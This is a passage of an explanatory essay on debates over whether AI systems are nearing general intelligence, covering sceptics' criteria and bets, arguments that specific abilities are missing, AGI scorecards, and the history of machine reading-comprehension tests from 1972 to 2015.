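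Deep Blue could have become ten times better at chess and still been unable to play draughts. GPT-3 improved at taking on other tasks, which Deep Blue never did, and this would be surprising if GPT-3's method could only produce narrow systems. The tasks may not have been entirely new, though, since GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the web, which contains most kinds of exercise.

*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a blog post from the same year, defends even game-playing programs as steps towards general intelligence. DeepMind went quickly from AlphaGo, which played Go, to MuZero, which used similar techniques to play other games too. The post also puts rough numbers on the continuum. If chess is 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 is 1%, then GPT-3 has covered three of the five factors of ten between chess and a person. The reviewer admits that the chess figure came from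 a crude rule of thumb and that other guesses would change the answer completely. The reviewer also accepts that the first-step fallacy is real. Researchers tune their methods to particular tasks and then expect progress to continue at the same rate, when they should expect diminishing returns.

Ngo also used another of Mitchell's points against her. She had cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things that are hard for people, such as chess, are easy for machines, while things any toddler can do are hard for them. Ngo wrote that mathematics and physics might then be easy for machines too. One could object that chess is finite and mathematics is not. In mathematics, at least, the open problems that AI solved in 2026 support Ngo. But they count less against Mitchell than they seem to, because her view, in line with the paradox, was always that the hard part is what toddlers do.

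### What would have impressed Ernest Davis

Unlike most sceptics, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who has worked on common sense for decades, has said what would change his mind. He did so in an August 2019 interview that AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019).

Davis said that researchers did not know how to give computers a basic commonsense understanding of the world, or how to represent the meaning of language or of what a computer sees through a camera. He said they also lacked a good theory of learning. He did not think the field was working on these problems. Its main approach was end-to-end deep learning, in which a single neural network learns to go from raw input to final answer without anyone designing the stages in between. Davis thought this was unlikely to succeed without "a major turnaround", in which researchers would engage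 directly with meaning and commonsense knowledge, and he expected the work to take decades after that. He said he would be surprised if AI reached human levels across the board within 50 years, that is, by 2069.

When the interviewer asked what a huge stride would look like, Davis said he would be impressed by a system that could answer every question in a set of science questions designed to be easy for people and hard for computers. He had once written a paper on how to compose such questions. He would also be impressed by a program that could "read basic narrative text and answer questions about it", or do the same with a film. He said startling progress on understanding would obviously change his timeline.

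These answers are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the first-step fallacy, because answering questions about stories is a single task. Davis evidently thought this task was special because following a story seems to take common sense in a way that chess does not. As with other reading tests, a machine might find the answers without following the story. Whether today's models meet his description depends on which stories and questions count.

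Davis's forecast already looks doubtful. The field scaled up deep learning instead of changing direction, and language models have since done much that he would not have expected from that approach. He could still turn out to be right about "across the board", which covers everything people do, including physical tasks that would need robots.

### Marcus's bets

Davis's frequent co-author, the psychologist Gary Marcus, has offered to bet on similar criteria. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and proposed a bet, which Mitchell suggested placing on the website Long Bets. Marcus (2022) set the stake at $100,000 and drew up five tests with Davis, of which AI would have to pass at least three. The easiest tests for most people were following a film and reading a novel. The most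 important condition for the novel was that the machine's answers go "beyond the literal text" (The Next Web, 2022).

Musk never took the bet, but Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a different one in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; read a new novel and answer questions about it; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn almost any new video game within hours |
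| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The best people in the world | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Davis devised the last task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, they narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the AI must get all 20 right.

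The scoring favours Marcus. Six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that did all six would still need two of the four hardest to beat him. Marcus could win against a machine that reads, codes and writes legal briefs as well as a professional. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus seem to have taken this into account. In early 2025, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Yet they also gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 96% chance that it would manage at least three of Marcus's proposed achievements by then. Three was the threshold in the bet he had offered Musk, so they expected him to be wrong about that one.

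*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 2 September 2026 that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero". By then Musk had moved his own date back and was predicting that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered a million dollars against this prediction and another against an earlier one, and that Musk answered neither offer.

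"Approximately zero" is the count given by Marcus, one of the two bettors, and the agreed panel of judges has not ruled. The count also depends on what the tasks demand. The tasks for films, biographies and legal briefs forbid inventing things, and the one for novels asks for reliable answers, so Brundage could count a model that gets 95 novels out of 100 right as a pass and Marcus could count it as a failure. The bet's rules are fairly generous, because the judges are to ask whether a task is feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. Marcus's count looks hardest to defend for the discovery and proof tasks, given what AI did in mathematics during 2026.

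Marcus has not changed his mind. At a conference in Dubai in December 2026, he said that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lacked reliability and deep comprehension, according to Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. Much of his argument is now about reliability. Reading unreliably is a different problem from being unable to understand stories at all, and engineers have often made machines reliable through many small improvements.

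### No single line

The philosopher Susan Schneider questions an assumption shared by everyone discussed so far, that there is a path from narrow to general intelligence, whether or not AI is on it. She calls language models "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some things and fall well short at others. To make one match a normal adult, its developers would have to remove some of its abilities as well as add the missing ones. So we shouldn't expect machines to pass through a humanlike stage on the way to greater intelligence.

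In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. On their account, a system is more general the more goals and environments it can handle. There are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any single intelligence score depends partly on the weights somebody chose.

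Whether a machine or a child scores higher overall can depend on how abilities are weighted, even when neither weighting is wrong. Suppose a machine scores 95 for reading and 20 for remembering what happened last week, and a child scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, the child is ahead by 65 to 57.5. If reading counts three times as much as memory, the machine is ahead by about 76 to 57.5.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning only that it works unlike ours. They expect strange systems to make strange mistakes. An image classifier, for example, can fail when someone alters a picture in ways people can't see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that are invisible to people, which counts against critics who take such failures as proof that the classifier never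 understood the picture. Humans also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure on one task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent score on one test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that it has abilities beyond that test.

If they are right, the first-step fallacy needs restating. Dreyfus's analogy of the monkey and the moon treats general intelligence as a single destination, but on this account there are only many different abilities that a system may or may not be able to acquire. That equally undermines the sceptic's claim that AI has made no progress towards general intelligence and the optimist's claim that it is halfway there.

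Their argument has less force against comparisons that don't depend on how tasks are weighted. When a new model does at least as well as its predecessor on every task and better on some, it has improved under any weighting. It also still makes sense to ask whether machines can match people. "The full range of cognitive tasks that people can do" is a very long list, but one can ask how much of it machines can do and whether known methods will cover the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently. A different design does make an uneven profile likely, but even the low points could be above the human level. A machine could be far better at mathematics than at reading stories and still read them better than any of us.

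## The view that specific abilities are still missing

Several of the best-known researchers in AI think language models are a real advance but still lack something important, though they disagree about what it is. Yann LeCun says it is the ability to predict what an action will do. François Chollet says it is learning new skills efficiently, Richard Sutton says it is learning from experience, and Ilya Sutskever says it is generalisation, or coping with cases unlike those in training. All four think the gap is one of kind. Demis Hassabis thinks so too, but with less confidence.

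### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional neural network, a design still used to interpret images, considers language models useful but a dead end as a route to human-level intelligence. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left in late 2025 to build an alternative at a new company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

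In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, Yann LeCun called today's AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He was thinking especially of agents, AI systems that carry out actions such as editing files or booking flights. A sensible agent would predict the consequences of an action before taking it, but LeCun said almost none could.

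To do this, an agent needs what he calls a world model, a function *f* that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts what comes next:

next state = *f*(present state, action)

A machine with a good *f* can plan by running several sequences of actions through the function, feeding each predicted state back in. It then carries out the sequence predicted to end closest to its goal. A robot meant to keep Rover the dog dry could compare opening the door with leaving it shut before touching the handle.

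One could try to learn *f* by training a network to predict the next frames of a video. The trouble is that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and unimportant. If Rover runs through the rain, nobody can say where each drop will land, yet a network that has to predict every pixel gets penalised for every misplaced drop. LeCun's remedy, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It works like this:

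1. A network called an encoder turns the present scene into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder also turns the scene that follows into a list of numbers.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes the first list, along with any action, and guesses the second list.
4. Training reduces the distance between the guess and the actual second list.

The encoder can leave the raindrops out of its list and keep the dog. It can also produce the same list for every scene, which makes prediction perfect but useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes this problem, known as collapse, and the usual fix, an extra term in the training formula that pushes the lists to carry as much information as possible.

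Some evidence suggests that the approach helps with planning. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) compares V-JEPA 2-AC, a system from LeCun's former employer Meta, with a method that plans by generating pixels. Under similar conditions, V-JEPA 2-AC needed about 16 seconds per action and the pixel method about four minutes. The difference in speed is a good reason to prefer JEPA to pixel prediction for controlling a robot, but it isn't evidence about whether a language model can have a world model.

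The best evidence against LeCun on that question came in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar video games with unexplained rules. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize, which ran the test, as finding that Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each game, including what the controls did. Marcus has campaigned for years for AI with symbolic world models and felt vindicated, though he added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. So a system descended from text prediction can model a small invented world. But LeCun's claim is about the much messier physical world, and he has not softened it. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, introduced his lecture at a computer vision conference that same month by saying that language alone will never bring AI into the physical world. LeCun had said at Brown that, at the very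 best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

### Whether mistakes pile up

LeCun's other well-known argument is about how language models write. They produce one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

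P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the chance halves roughly every 0.69/*e* tokens, where *e* is the error rate. It therefore halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate and every 700 at 0.1%, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can write only ten times as much with the same chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that language models "cannot be made factual", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

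The algebra is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions. LeCun's slide included the words "assuming independence of errors". According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun admitted in a 2024 interview that this was a strong assumption.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply that most tokens are easy. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. These "key" tokens include factual claims and logical connectives, while the rest follow from grammar and what the text has already established. If the easy tokens are almost never wrong, the chance of a correct answer depends on the number of key tokens, *k*, rather than the total number of tokens. That chance is about (1 − *e*)ᵏ, where *e* is the chance of an error on each key token.

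Even if only key tokens matter, the chance of a correct answer still declines exponentially with length, just 11 times slower. With 9% key tokens and a 1% error rate on each, a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens and a 40% chance of being right, compared with 1 in 23,000 if every token mattered. But a 10,000-token answer has 900 key tokens, and its chance is about 1 in 8,500. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens, *k*, grows more slowly than the length of the text. If *k* grew with the square root of the length, for example, 10,000 tokens would contain 100 key ones and the chance would be 37%. Arbuzov and colleagues think something like this is true, on the grounds that even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

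Recovery from errors is a stronger objection to LeCun's argument. Miranda suggests treating the model as either on track or off track at each step, with some chance of getting back on. If a model goes off track 1% of the time and, once off, has a 10% chance per step of returning, in the long run it is on track 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or 91%, of the time. That figure doesn't fall as the answer gets longer. Miranda expects recovery to matter most when a model works with a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a proof.

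Results from 2026 fit this picture much better than they fit the original formula. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At only ten tokens a line, that is five million tokens. If errors could not be repaired, even a 50% chance of success would require an error rate below one in seven million tokens. The AI far more likely made many mistakes and fixed them when the code failed to run.

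*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) discusses the finding that language models reliably correct an error when told that it came from someone else, but often miss the same error in their own writing. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models mostly had the ability to correct these errors but weren't using it.

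*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that the debate about accumulating errors misses a worse problem. Accumulating errors could stop a model from carrying out a good plan, but a model might never learn to plan at all. The paper tests this with a map on which several paths lead out from one point, and the model must write down the path that reaches a given goal. The only hard step is the first one, choosing the right path. During training, however, the model always sees the correct steps so far, so it can predict nearly every step by following the path it is already on, and it ends up choosing the first step at random. Training the model to write the path backwards from the goal solved the problem, which suggests that the failure comes from one way of training rather than from a limit on language models in general.

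### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet's complaint is about what high scores measure. In 2019 he defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", as Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, quote him. The definition takes three other things into account. Priors are what the system has built in at the start, experience is how much practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from the practice. Leaving out some technical weights, his formula amounts to:

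intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after five million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A developer can get a program to almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice data, so skill alone is not evidence of intelligence. A perfect score on a children's reading test is not evidence of it either if the machine trained on millions of similar passages.

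The inefficiency of machine learning matters a great deal for tasks that have little data, such as a job that only three people in the world do or a problem that came up this morning. Kaplan thought it was irrelevant to the technology's impact, and he has a point where practice data is plentiful, since a translator who needed a billion sentences to learn French is still a good translator.

As a remedy, Chollet favours program synthesis, which he has pursued since 2025 at his company Ndea. A neural network guides a search for a short program that reproduces a few examples. Given the pairs 2 → 5, 3 → 7 and 10 → 21, the search might find "double the number and add one", which can then be applied to any other number. Three examples are enough because very few short programs fit all of them, whereas a neural network would normally need many more examples to learn the rule.

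Chollet also designed the ARC-AGI tests, in which a system must work out unfamiliar rules for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version. The result led him to move his estimate for AGI earlier, and he said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

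### Learning from experience

Sutton belongs to this group, although people who believe in scaling often cite his essay on the bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he does not think language models follow from that essay, because they depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge in the form of text, as well as on enormous amounts of computation. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as general methods overtook hand-built programs.

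Sutton's main objection is that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, when it should be learning to predict what will happen. For example, if someone follows a chatbot's advice on fixing a dripping tap and reports that the kitchen is now flooded, the chatbot can apologise and suggest something else, but its parameters don't change, and it will give the next person the same advice. Sutton also argues that without a goal in the world, nothing makes one answer better than another, so the system has nothing to learn from. Animals constantly learn from consequences, and he said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

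Sutton has been working on a remedy, a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Its agent learns from a continuous stream of observations, actions and rewards, with no separate training phase. The agent sets itself subgoals, learns a skill for reaching each one, learns to predict what each skill will lead to, and uses those predictions to plan. He admits that parts of the design require better algorithms for continual learning than anyone has.

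Language models are less cut off from experience than before. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers already gives them some, and Genewein and colleagues think that training on interactions with simulations and the real world may make up for a shortage of human text. But this learning happens before the model is released. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* credits GPT-6 Astra with learning how an unfamiliar game works during a session, but notes that "the learning dies with the run". Sutton's objection still stands, though over the last year it has weakened to a claim about what happens after training.

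### Models that test better than they work

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and did as much as anyone to make scaling the industry's strategy, so his change of emphasis attracted attention. In November 2025 he told the same podcaster that AI had had an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He thought making everything a hundred times bigger would make a difference but not transform what AI could do.

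Sutskever was bothered that models did so well on difficult tests and so much worse in ordinary use. He described a model that is asked to fix a bug and introduces a second one. When the user points this out, it fixes the second bug and brings back the first. He suggested that developers, without meaning to cheat, choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. To illustrate the result, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, but more extreme.

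Like Chollet, Sutskever thinks machines need too much practice and get too little general ability from it. His remedy is hard to assess because he has kept it mostly private at his new company, Safe Superintelligence. He did hint that value functions are important. These estimate how well a task is going, so that a learner doesn't have to wait for the final result. People's emotions seem to do something similar. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years.

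### How close a missing idea could be

In December 2025 Hassabis said that the industry must push scaling as far as possible, because scaled-up versions of current systems will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two more big breakthroughs would be necessary. He usually says that current systems are weak at learning after training and at long-term planning, and that they are inconsistent, since the same system can win a gold medal in a mathematics olympiad and then make mistakes in school arithmetic.

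His forecast for AGI has moved closer quickly. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, quotes him as saying in early 2026 that it "could arrive in 5 years". By October, The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it in two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". His standard for AGI is high. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

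A gap of kind need not take long to close, as Hassabis's position illustrates. Someone who believes in such a gap but thinks a well-funded laboratory will find the missing idea next year can expect AGI sooner than Robin Hanson does, who thinks no great idea is missing but expected the work to take centuries. LeCun and Hassabis both think new ideas are necessary, but they disagree about how many, and about how much of the existing methods will remain in use once someone finds them.

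### Ten abilities and a zero

The scorecard in *A Definition of AGI* is the best attempt so far to say which abilities are missing. Hendrycks and colleagues based its ten areas on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test scores. The points by area, out of ten each, were:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
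| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

The tests for long-term memory storage cover things most people do without trying, such as recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation or summarizing the ending of a user's draft novel the day after reading it. Both models scored zero on every part. They also scored zero for avoiding made-up facts, which counts for four of the ten points for memory retrieval. The three points GPT-5 lost for reasoning fit Chollet's complaint quite well. Two were for induction, which means working out a rule from examples, and the third was for adapting to a sorting rule that the player has to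 discover from being told "right" or "wrong".

A zero in the table may not mean that an ability needs a new method. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning in 2023, and GPT-5 scored seven points two years later. Developers achieved this with larger models and much more reinforcement learning, and people disagree about whether that counts as a new method. The zero for memory storage has lasted longer, which makes it somewhat better evidence that the gap is one of kind, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

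Critics have focused on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the areas equally, because a lack of memory matters more than a lack of speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, so one very low score pulls down the overall score. GPT-5's four sub-scores for working memory are 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100. Their ordinary average is 43.8 and their adjusted geometric mean is 1.9. An ordinary average is suitable if abilities can substitute for one another, and a geometric mean if all of them are necessary. No formula can settle which is true of general intelligence, because that is close to the original question.

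The project's page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models have come out since. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that he gave no definition or test. GPT-6 Astra would surely beat GPT-5's 57 points, but if its learning ends with the session, as Forrester reported, it would still do badly on the shopping list.

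### What researchers expected, and what happened to paid work

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents in all, about two thirds of them academics.

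This is decent evidence that doubt about scaling was common among researchers, but weak evidence that the doubters were right. The respondents chose to take part, and few of them worked at the companies doing the scaling. The survey question also left "current approaches" undefined. Models trained heavily to reason had been around for only a few months, so some respondents may have been thinking of models trained simply to predict more text. If several more years of reinforcement learning led to AGI in 2028, both sides could cite the survey and claim to have been right.

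Later in 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced a more direct measure of what AI can do, the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. An AI agent gets the freelancer's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

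A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to explain on some versions of the view that abilities are missing. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out precise abstractions. It proposes that developers build such abstractions for other fields by hand, for example as networks of linked facts, and train small specialist models on them. Animation and architecture have nothing like a proof checker, so on this account progress there should have been slow. Sutskever's worry that models do well on tests but badly at work also looks less serious here, because the test consists of work tasks.

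The index is much weaker evidence against Sutton's view. A freelance project comes with everything the worker needs and ends on delivery, so an agent loses nothing by forgetting it afterwards. An employee who forgot every project would be far less useful by the end of the first year than one who remembered them, and the index cannot measure that difference. It also doesn't cover work in the physical world, where LeCun thinks the real difficulty lies. Even on these self-contained jobs, the best agent fell short of the freelancer nearly six times out of ten.

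## Machines on reading tests, from story programs to the first human-level scores

Researchers have been asking machines questions about children's stories since 1972, so we have a long record to compare with these arguments about what machines lack. Machines seemed to read as well as people in 1990 and again in 2018, and in both cases we can say fairly exactly how they got their scores.

### The top that Jack already had

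It is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet have gone to the shops to buy presents. Janet decides to get a top. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a top and will make her take it back.

What does "it" mean? A program that matches each pronoun with the last suitable thing mentioned will choose the top Jack has at home, and send Janet back to the shop with that. Charniak (1972), in *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, proposed a model that gets this right by using background knowledge about presents:

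1. The mention of a present activates several small routines, called demons, each of which checks the rest of the story for one particular fact.
2. One demon checks whether the person receiving the present already owns such a thing.
3. When Penny says that Jack has a top, this demon adds a prediction that Jack may want Janet to return the new one.
4. "He will make you take it back" matches the prediction, and in the prediction the thing going back is the new top.

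Another of Charniak's examples requires some knowledge of how people get what they want. Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and tells him that the paints make it look funny. The question is why she said that.

Nobody gave this model a reading test. Charniak was interested in the reasoning and largely set aside turning English sentences into a form a program could reason with. Three years later, his *Organization and Inference in a Frame-Like System of Common Sense Knowledge* replaced the demons with "frames", each holding what people know about one routine topic, such as shopping at a supermarket. Frames were fiddly too. In one story, a wheel on Jack's shopping cart sticks, so he gets a second cart and finishes his shopping. The program has to explain why Jack moved his groceries to the second cart, a step the story leaves out. A frame that only lists the steps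 of shopping, including "put each item in the cart", doesn't contain the reason. Charniak had to add another frame about carrying things in carts, with the fact that a cart carries only what is in it.

He admitted he had little to say about how a program would select the right frame. If a story describes a street with a supermarket, a bank and a shoe repair shop, the program probably shouldn't activate all its information about shopping, banking and shoes. The jockey's quarrel in Dreyfus's horse race poses the same difficulty.

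### A human-level score in 1990

Charniak noticed that his frames were much like the "scripts" that Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had developed independently. A script is a stock sequence of events for a familiar situation. In the restaurant script, a customer comes in, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Given only that John went to a restaurant, ordered lobster, paid and left, a program with this script can answer that he ate lobster. SAM, a program written at Yale in the 1970s, picked a script from its collection and filled in the blanks from the text. PAM, also from Yale, reasoned about people's goals instead, so it could handle stories that followed no script.

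At the University of California, Los Angeles, Butler, Baker and colleagues (1990), in *Benchmarking Text Understanding Systems to Human Performance*, compared programs like these with schoolchildren. They took one text from each of six programs, along with the questions that the program could answer about it, and gave all six to about 300 pupils. There were 48 questions worth up to two points each. The averages were:

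| Reader | Score out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Sixth grade (about age 11) | 69.3 |
| Eighth grade (about age 13) | 72.4 |
| Eleventh grade (about age 16, honours English classes) | 81.5 |
| The six programs combined | 81.0 |

So the programs read about as well as good 16-year-olds, on texts their own programmers had picked to show what the programs could do. One of the six, JULIP, got full marks even though it could understand only one text and answer three questions about it. The pupils had to read all six texts, and some got bored and gave silly answers towards the end. They could also lose marks for using knowledge from outside the story. In one story, a man named Richard nearly hits someone with his car and then has three drinks. When asked why he got drunk, some pupils answered that he was an alcoholic, though the story implied that he was upset.

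The programs did worst on the few questions that had to be answered from knowledge of the world rather than from the text. Two programs were asked such questions and got four of the six available points, which put one of them below the weakest group of readers. Butler and colleagues rightly called this result tentative, since the six points came from only three questions.

### Borrowing tests from schools

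The obvious remedy was to test programs on stories and questions that their programmers had not chosen. For Deep Read, the 1999 word-matching program, Hirschman and colleagues bought about 120 short news-style stories written for pupils in grades three to six who needed extra help with reading. They kept half unseen for the final test. Each story came with five questions, beginning with who, what, when, where and why.

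One story, about the Library of Congress, comes with the question "Who gave books to the new library?" The correct answer is the sentence about Thomas Jefferson helping the library get started by "giving it 6,457 of his books". That sentence shares only the word "books" with the question, so it scores 1. Stripping word endings turns "gave" and "giving" into the same word, which raises the score to 2. The program also had a list of names and a rule that the answer to a "who" question is a person, so "Thomas Jefferson" raises the score to 3.

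These refinements helped less than one might expect. By the strictest measure, plain word matching found the right sentence 28% of the time, and adding automatic handling of word endings, names and pronouns raised this to 33%. When Hirschman and colleagues had people mark the names and pronouns by hand, to see how the program would do if it identified them perfectly, the score rose only to 36%. The highest possible score was 89%, because some questions had no single sentence that answered them. Most of the gap between 36% and 89% was therefore due to something other than grammar. A year later, a rival system with hand-written rules for each type of question reached 40%.

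### Third grade as a milestone

In March 2009, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel asked 21 AI researchers at the AGI-09 conference in Washington when AI would reach four milestones: passing for human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grader (a child of about eight), doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing human intelligence (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010).

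The respondents agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, though if intelligence were a single scale, the third-grade milestone would clearly come before the Nobel one. One respondent thought Nobel-level science would be easier for a machine than the Turing test, because a scientist doesn't have to fake human quirks. Another thought the third-grade milestone might come first, because advances in language processing could get a machine through the exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

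AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives 2040 as the median date for an even chance of AI passing the Turing test, and warns that people who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic than most. Yet imagining an extra $100 billion a year in funding moved respondents' predictions by only a few years, and many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. So a group selected for its enthusiasm about AGI mostly saw a gap of kind. With only 21 respondents, six of them doctoral students, the survey is weak evidence of what the field believed. But the remark about the third-grade exam describes the next ten years well.

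### Turtles, puddings and missing words

In 2013 the best-known test of this sort was MCTest, which used invented stories for seven-year-olds. In one story, James the Turtle eats two jars of pudding in a grocery store, then walks to a fast food restaurant, orders 15 bags of fries, doesn't pay and heads home. One question is what James did after he ordered the fries. The right answer, "went home without paying", is worded differently in the story, while a wrong answer, "went to the grocery store", appears word for word, so a program that only looks for the words of each answer will tend to choose the wrong one.

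Richardson and colleagues had learned to block easier tricks too. If a question asks for the dog's name and only one of the four answer choices appears in the story, a program can pick it without understanding the story. They therefore required that whenever the right answer appeared in the story, at least two wrong answers did too. Even so, a baseline that compared words and the distances between them got about 60% on the larger set of 500 stories, compared with 25% for guessing. Over the next three years, better systems reached about 70%.

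Neural networks did poorly on MCTest at first because 2,000 questions were far too few to train them. Two tests from 2015 avoided this problem by using software to write the questions. For the Children's Book Test, Felix Hill and colleagues at Facebook took 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, removed a word from the twenty-first, and offered ten words to fill the gap. When the missing word was a name, people got about 82% right and the best network got 67%. When it was a preposition, such as "on" or "at", an ordinary language model got 79% and people got 71%. A preposition usually depends on the few words around it, so that part of the test required little ability to follow a story.

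Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, introduced the other test in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*. Articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites came with short bullet-point summaries. The researchers removed a name from a summary line and asked the machine to restore it from the article. They worried that a machine might guess the answer without reading, as anyone could with a headline about a bra that helps you beat breast X. So they replaced every name with an arbitrary label, such as "entity 3", and shuffled the labels from article to article. The method produced over a million questions, and their best networks answered 64% of those in the CNN set correctly.

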